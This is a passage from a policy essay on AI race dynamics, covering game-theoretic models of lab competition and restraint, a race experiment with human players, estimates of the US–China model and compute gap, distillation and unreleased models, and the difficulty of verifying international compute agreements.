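Adding labs makes the open race worse, so each lab has more to gain from an agreement. Each is about as tempted to break it as before, but more labs could do so. Reducing *k* nearly halves the temptation, but it also makes the open race less bad, so an agreement is less valuable. Labs might then be willing to keep an agreement but see little need to make one.

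One lab slowing down alone would reduce risk less than a common rule. If one of three labs cut its research share to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, as their model suggests that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to taking more care.

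In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if *P* ÷ *B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and by speeding up if it is smaller. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. Gan assumes a prize *P* of three times *B*, at which a lab's restraint leads a single rival to slow down but leads three rivals to speed up. New labs therefore weaken voluntary restraint even when they are no less responsible than the old ones. Gan does not expect even a joint promise, such as the White House accord of September 2026, to slow the race without a binding limit on speed.

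### Sharing results

Labs could also remove the incentive to race by publishing everything. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier. A lab that does more research then brings everyone's arrival forward equally and gains no advantage over its rivals. It also makes every lab's systems more dangerous, so it can no longer ignore most of the harm. The hurdle falls to *r*, as it does under a common rule, and the labs choose the coordinated pace of 69 months without enforcement.

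This hurdle does not depend on *N*, so new labs do no harm as long as they publish too. This is the most favourable result for diffusion in any of these models. Instant copying does not make the dangerous capabilities arrive sooner here, because labs that can't profit from being first do very little research.

Real releases fall short of this ideal in three ways. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start in the meantime, which brings back part of the contest. A lab that keeps some research private again has a reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, and a rival that read them all without publishing its own could get ahead of everyone else. Publishing a model's parameters months after its release while keeping the training methods secret, for example, would fall well short of what Gan describes.

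A leader could instead share some of its results in return for restraint. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. In their model, a follower promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

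Payment alone would not keep the follower out of the race, because once the leader was far enough ahead it would have no reason to keep paying, and the follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. This arrangement can hold even if neither side can perfectly monitor the other.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, which none of the three main arguments about diffusion quite predicts. A follower has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Narrowing a gap of several years might therefore make a bargain possible, but narrowing it too far might prevent one. If everyday improvements in AI bring little benefit, however, a leader can persuade a follower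 that is far enough behind to stay out.

### People who fell behind

All these results assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited players online, paired them, and asked each to run a company racing another to develop a technology.

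In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A player moved forward one step by choosing Safe and one and a half by choosing Unsafe. Players also earned a small payoff each round, shown here for the player making the choice.

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 units, and players who tied shared them. A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, and for a player who always chose Unsafe it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

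Under these rules, a player could gain a lot by choosing Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length the rules implied, two players who always chose Safe would each get 50 + 9 = 59. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win by half a step. Even in the group with the 90% maximum, the player's chance of a setback would be only 10%, so the expected payoff would be about 99. But if both players in that group always chose Unsafe, each would expect only about 7.

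Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 players in 172 pairs, leaving out the first round. Both of their preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. By the paper's estimates, a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. This estimate applies when the player's own last move was Safe and the race was fairly level.

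Falling behind had a smaller effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, players were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again the further ahead they were. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

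The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that careless development spreads from one rival to another than that falling behind causes it. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could hurt everyone. A player who was behind could catch up only by choosing Unsafe in rounds when the opponent chose Safe. A developer that can copy the leader has another way to catch up, and may have less reason to take risks.

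## Does diffusion really rule out a decisive lead?

The optimistic view of diffusion depends on the idea that a developer that can copy the leader should never fall far behind. Graylin remarks that America's extra spending buys a week or two at the top of the rankings. That is reassuring only if the rankings cover everything that could make a lead decisive, and they cover only released models. A developer might still pull ahead with an unreleased model, or by running far more copies of a model that everybody has.

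### How far behind the followers are

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top-scoring model was always American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. They found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had estimated in October 2025. The two comparisons overlap, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

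Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the calculation. It scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scores 158.2. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind in time but only 4% behind GPT-5.5 in score. Its score is also uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of 148 to 159. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from 150 points with GPT-5 to 158 with GPT-5.5, so an error of a few points could change the estimated lag by months.

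The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag. In spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 on nine benchmarks, two of them with questions that developers could not have trained on, and placed V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly equal to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in cybersecurity, software development and abstract reasoning.

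Moonshot's next model, K3, divided opinion further in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only those two models, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3* estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and more probably six.

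K3's abilities were uneven, so the choice of tests made a large difference. K3 led a coding ranking based on which results people prefer. On Epoch AI's hardest mathematics questions, however, it got only about 39% right and lagged far behind, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But a developer can choose tests that suit its model. thezvi also noted that Moonshot had run K3 at maximum effort, which typically uses much more computation than similar tests of the American models.

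Some of the smallest estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models are percentages. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April 2026, according to *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by a state newspaper, gave about 3% in October.

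Such figures are hard to interpret because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. In the coding ranking, K3 had 1,679 points and Fable 5 had 1,631, a difference of 3%. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the difference would shrink to less than 2%, although the models would be no better or worse.

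An average can also hide a large gap in the abilities that would matter most in a conflict. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in tasks such as developing programs that exploit software flaws. A state four months behind in general could be much further behind in attacking computer networks.

The gap may also be widening again. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

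### Chips spread more slowly than models

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then inferred the likely mix of chips from Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

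China is roughly two years behind in the size of its largest AI data centres, compared with perhaps four to eight months in the quality of its released models. Huawei's Horinger site is now about as large as the world's largest site was in August 2024, which had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's records. The size of the world's largest site has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about 1.7 times its present size. At its recent pace, the size of the world's largest site would grow about fourfold over the same period.

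Developers can spread training over several sites, so a country's total capacity matters too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total power capacity of data centres at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. But these totals include ordinary data centres as well as those built for AI, and Huawei's chips do less computation with the same electricity. Parrack's estimate that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China is therefore compatible with a much smaller gap in electricity.

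Smuggling would not easily remove the difference. Advanced chips need a special kind of fast memory, which Huawei struggles to obtain. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as its suppliers in China could provide, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

A follower can train a good model with fewer chips if others have already found out what works. But it still needs many chips to run the model widely, which is why Goldstein and Salib proposed splitting computing power as well as sharing the model. A country with nine times its rival's computing power could run more copies of the same model and use the extra ones to write software, search for weaknesses in foreign networks or do research on the next model. The rival could not remove this advantage by copying the model, so even instant diffusion of software could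 not rule out a lead that came from chips.

### What distillation can copy

Distillation makes good use of scarce chips. The stronger model's answers often include worked solutions, so a developer that trains on them doesn't have to spend compute on all the trial and error that led to them.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

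How much of China's progress distillation explains is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reported that, according to one unnamed American official, Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several, and in talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. The sources' interests may shape their accounts, since an official who wants tighter controls has reason to stress copying, while people close to the developers have reason to stress the developers' engineering. Neither account includes a measurement of how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

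A follower that relies on distillation alone cannot catch up with a leader that keeps improving. Suppose the leader releases each model three months after finishing it, and the follower needs another three months to collect the model's answers and train on them. The follower is then always six months behind. It could shorten its own three months by working faster, but it has no control over the release date. To catch up, it must also do its own research or combine what it learns from several leaders.

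Distillation may also help followers more with some abilities than with others. thezvi called K3 "somewhat distilled" and judged it closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Distillation would produce this pattern if it helped mostly with the later stages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness in cyberattacks. One possible reason is that American developers block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves a follower few answers to copy.

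A crackdown on distillation would therefore probably slow Chinese developers without stopping them. It would also make little difference to a secret project, whose models rivals could not distil anyway.

### Models that rivals have not seen

Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no overall score for it. If a follower is six months behind the best released model, and the leader finished that model three months before releasing it, the follower may be nine months behind the leader.

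The best public evidence of what happens inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

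*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

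If AI causes most of the speed-up, a developer can do research faster by using its best internal model, which its rivals cannot use. This would help a leader extend its lead before anyone could copy the model. But METR studied only Anthropic, and other companies may have sped up just as much. Its estimate is therefore evidence that progress has become faster, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic has pulled away from its rivals.

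Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. As a result, rivals could not use the report to find out whether Anthropic has a large hidden advantage. The redactions do not prove that it has one, because a company would protect its trade secrets even if they were worth little.

Outsiders can learn about internal models very late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published this judgement on 5 November, almost four months after that date.

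### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. In the example at the start, developer A gained 5 points a month and developer B copied each advance after six months, so B trailed by 30 points. If A gains 10 points a month and B still needs six months, B trails by 60. thezvi made the same point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, writing that "the months are denser now".

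The result is similar if B does its own research and gets the same speed-up six months after A. For six months, A gains 10 points a month and B gains 5, so the gap widens from 30 points to 60. After that, both gain 10 points a month and the gap stays at 60. B still reaches each level six months after A, but it is now twice as far behind in capability.

Now suppose that an advantage of 50 points would let A disable B's defences. A has that advantage all the time at the new pace, though it would never have had it at the old one. A steady six-month lag therefore does not rule out a decisive lead. To keep the gap at 30 points, B would have to cut the copying lag to three months, or to six weeks if A doubled its pace again.

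Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or how many points it would take. Better AI may also strengthen defences, so the advantage A needs could grow as both sides improve. In that case, a doubled gap might give A no more power over B than before.

### Keeping to a slowdown when progress is hidden

Hidden progress also affects whether two developers can agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those extremes. A disaster is possible only when at least one firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. It could then strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

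Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. If both advance together, both earn more, but each would like to be ahead. Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing:

- Racing: both firms always go at full speed.
- Pacing: a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader at some point pauses to let it do so, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research. If they start too far beyond the safe level, they may race instead.

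Whether racing or pacing is stable depends on the risk of disaster. In the simplest version, the yearly rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is above the safe level. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible, because each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and non-stop racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

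In the middle range, a leader gains from slowing down only if its rival will also slow down after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that never stops racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is small, but it is enough to make the leader race. This weakens the hope that a clear leader would choose to use its lead for safety.

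In the version with hidden progress, each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay *L*. A firm that goes at full speed until then gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*), which it keeps permanently because both firms then race at the same speed. If the delay is a year and firms doing safety research progress at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), the cheating firm would gain six months' worth of full-speed progress.

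To see how the delay and the danger interact, take the made-up values *g* = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0.8. A year of full-speed progress then multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's to 45% of what it was. If the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, the paper's formulas give these limits.

| Yearly rate of disaster above the safe level | Longest hidden delay at which pacing is stable |
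|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing is never stable |
| 12% | 3 months |
| 15% | 7 months |
| 20% | 14 months |
| 30% | 30 months |
| 50% or more | Any delay |

Firms that hid their work for a year could still sustain pacing if they estimated the danger at 20%, but not if they estimated it at 15%. In this version of the model, mutual racing remains stable at every delay, even when the danger is high. Shorter delays therefore make restraint possible but don't ensure that firms choose it.

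The model leaves out copying, which would weaken the temptation to cheat. If the honest firm could copy the cheat's AI system soon after its deployment, the lead would not last and would be worth less. Diffusion therefore helps once a rival can see a capability, but it does not shorten the time before that.

### Would a lead become domination?

A large lead is not necessarily decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual reasoning for why it would be. AI that matches the best humans at every mental task would automate most work, which would speed up economic growth and technological progress and so give the winner military superiority. They accept this for part of their argument, but question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely. If it could not, losing the race would be much less frightening, because the other countries could resist together and might later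 catch up.

Each step in that chain takes time, and a rival can use that time to copy. Ding's example is electricity, which took decades to transform armies. Suppose an army reorganises around a new kind of AI at a steady rate over ten years, and its rival gets the same AI six months later. After five years the first army is 50% of the way through and the second is 45%. If the change took only six months, the first army would have finished by the time the second began. Anthropic expects armies to adopt new AI capabilities within weeks, which is in effect the second case.

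Electricity is a fair comparison for uses of AI that require new equipment, trained staff and different habits of command, but a poorer one for cyberattacks, since a state can run a new model on computers it already owns. People also had to do all the engineering for electrification themselves. AI that could design weapons and reorganise supply chains might speed up its own adoption, though building factories and running tests would still take time.

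Much therefore depends on whether AI research speeds up far more than it has so far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that people who expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, have more reason to think that an early lead would bring domination. A doubling of the pace falls far short of that, but according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If progress that now takes ten years took one, a six-month lag would equal five years at today's pace, and the decades-long timescale Ding describes would be a less reliable guide.

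Doubts about domination also don't guarantee that developers will cooperate. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can never dominate each other, yet the prospect of higher profits can be enough to make them race or cheat.

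## How diffusion changes the cost of checking compliance

If the prospect of higher profits can make a firm cheat, parties to an agreement need a way to catch cheats even when nobody can win a decisive lead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the parties use their declared computing power as they claim, and that nobody has hidden computing power elsewhere. Diffusion makes the first task harder by adding developers whose declared work must be checked, and the second harder because training that needs less computing power can be hidden in a smaller building.

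### What inspectors would count or watch

| Object of inspection | What inspectors would do | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Record new chips at the factory and find those already sold | A smaller cluster becoming dangerous |
| Data centres | Search satellite images and electricity records | More sites, and a smaller cluster becoming dangerous |
| Large training runs | Compare what the chips do with what their owner declared | More sites, and a smaller run becoming dangerous |
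| Research staff | Interview them and protect whistleblowers | More developers and more trained people |
| Internal models | Test models that developers have not released | More developers |

New chips are the easiest to count, because few companies can make them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would track every new AI chip. Outside monitored sites, it would allow no more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) or their equivalent in one place. Chips already sold are harder to find, and governments would have to search for them with supply records, informants and spies. If a new developer rents registered chips, governments have no additional chips to find.

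Inspectors can look for hidden data centres partly by their electricity use, but small ones are hard to pick out. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres use at least that much, and so do many large hospitals, hotels and cold stores.

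Once inspectors have found a site, they need to know what its chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma: states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check:

- Security features inside the chips would keep a record of their work.
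- Devices attached to network cables would intercept the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors would measure things like power use, and inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies would gather their own evidence.

Baker and colleagues think each of these methods could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. But states could probably get around the three technical methods until engineers solve several difficult problems. The three that rely on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. All six are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

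Whistleblowing is less likely to expose small projects. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 staff then has a 98% chance of being exposed within the year, but one with 20 staff has only a 33% chance. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, so inspectors could plausibly keep track of them. Diffusion would enlarge that group. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, some aimed at covert projects and others at organisations that have declared their work.

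As the number of developers grows, the models they use internally become the most expensive to check, because every company has its own models, tools and security rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Independent evaluators inside each company would monitor these figures. Ten companies would therefore need roughly ten teams of evaluators, even if they all rented chips in the same data centre.

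### How efficiency gains shrink the smallest dangerous project

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. The researchers combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, then compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, each trained with one recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units when computing power grew by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Better methods added about 0.297 units a year at the frontier. Matching a year of that improvement through computing power alone would have required e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much.

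At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years from now. The next table converts such figures into numbers of chips. It assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws one kilowatt, and that a training run lasts 100 days. The last column uses a slower, threefold yearly gain, which Scher and colleagues take from an earlier study.

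| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold gain) | H100s needed | Power (megawatts) | H100s needed (threefold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 4.8 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.13 | 1,100 |

At the sixfold rate, a project that now needs one of the world's larger data centres could, within two years, fit into any of many thousands of buildings. It would also be too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe.

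The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got results ranging from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, depending on which family of models they used. After two years, the requirement could therefore be between 4 × 10^22 and 10^26. They also left out distilled models, so a cheating developer that trained on a stronger model's answers might need even less.

While one company keeps an efficient training method secret, no other developer can use it to cheat on an agreement. Once the method spreads, anyone with a medium-sized cluster can use it, so inspectors have more places to search even if no new developer has reached the frontier.

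Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict research as well as computing power. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. After two more years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, however, the same chips could produce a model that takes 10^24 operations today in 50 days. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing power would fail without it.

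### Limits that the frontier has already slipped under

A limit of 10^26 operations may already be too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that regulators who relied only on a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. With a limit of 10^25, inspectors would have to find clusters of 2,900 H100s instead of 29,000.

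The forum user backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). One such plan would let developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

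Even a cap on computing power that inspectors enforced perfectly would leave more than half of the usual progress in place if research continued at the same speed. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year, of which better methods alone could supply about 0.3. The plausible range for the share of progress that would remain is about a fifth to nine tenths.

Some developers have suggested limiting something closer to capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

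However, loss does not measure some important improvements. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

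Developers could also cheat on the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is.

Limits on loss or capability also require inspectors to test the models of every developer that might exceed them, whereas a limit on computing power lets inspectors ignore any developer with too few chips. If efficiency gains force negotiators to switch from limiting computing power to limiting loss or capability, each new developer will add more to the cost of inspection.

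### Does concentrated computing power solve the problem?

Know-how may spread while computing power stays in a few places. Under the assumptions in the table above, Huawei's Horinger site, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. A developer with 5,000 H100s would need 19 months. Inspectors who cared only about runs of that size could watch the large sites and ignore most of the world's data centres.

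The capacity of the world's largest computing site is also growing, recently by a factor of about 3.3 each year. If frontier models keep using much of that capacity, an agreement about frontier models could raise its threshold every year and exclude older capabilities. The number of sites to inspect might then stay small, even if many developers could reproduce last year's best model.

Whether this works depends on how far the agreement slows progress. Under a complete halt, the forbidden level of capability stays fixed, and the computing power needed to exceed it falls by a factor of six each year if efficient methods keep spreading. If the parties let the frontier advance at its usual 0.55 units a year, better methods supply only 0.297 of those units, so the computing power needed to exceed the limit grows by a factor of e^((0.55 − 0.297) ÷ 0.168), or about 4.5, each year. At half that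 pace, it falls by only about 12% a year. Moderate pacing could therefore rely on inspecting large clusters for much longer than a halt could. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the smallest cluster that can produce a dangerous model keeps shrinking under either kind of agreement.

A developer can also hide a secret project among the legitimate work at a large declared site. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job their chips perform, so that auditors can check what share of their computing power goes to improving capabilities. In their example, pacing reduces that share from 66% to 20%. They warn that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

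An error of that size would not hide a company that ignored the agreement and stayed at 66%, but it could hide a dangerous training run. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, the world's largest site, has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. If the error were 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a site that size could conceal about 70,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in six weeks. Auditors also could not confirm that a company was keeping to the 0.06% research share in Gan's model of a common rule. Concentration therefore makes suspicious sites easier to find, but the auditing inside them must be very precise.

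Concentration may also be temporary. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement between the two countries with most of the chips would then need new members, each with its own sites and staff to inspect. Control over chip sales could delay this, since newcomers would still have to buy hardware even if they knew every method.

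### How much can a state afford to reveal?

Rivals may refuse inspections even when both would gain from an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, their government may gain more by using the information against the inspected state than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating would require a state to reveal more than it safely can.

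Iraq in the 1990s is one case. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed access to them. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The Iraqi office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it still had weapons to hide, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

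Their model also gives the minimum. Let λ be the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors detect a project that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the cheat loses when the agreement ends, *G* is what success would gain it, and *k* is the cost of the project. Leaving out discounting within the period, a state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

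Both λ and τ count against the cheater on the left-hand side, because a successful project exposes the cheating and ends the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that *S* = 20 and *k* = 1.

| Case | λ | *G* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 100 | 39% |
| Secret projects succeed more quickly | 20% | 100 | 94% |
| Copying also halves the gain from success | 20% | 50 | 31% |

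Diffusion can raise or lower the standard that monitoring has to meet. Efficient methods let a secret project finish sooner, so monitors have to be much better at finding it. But if rivals could copy the result quickly, success would be worth less and monitoring could be looser. This second effect is weaker when the cheater can keep its finished system hidden.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the forbidden activity is small, fast, possible at many sites or hard to distinguish from civilian work. AI training fits all four descriptions better as it gets cheaper. How much an inspection exposes depends on which other secrets are kept near the thing being inspected. In a data centre, these could include model parameters, training code, customers' data and the layout of a site that a rival might want to sabotage.

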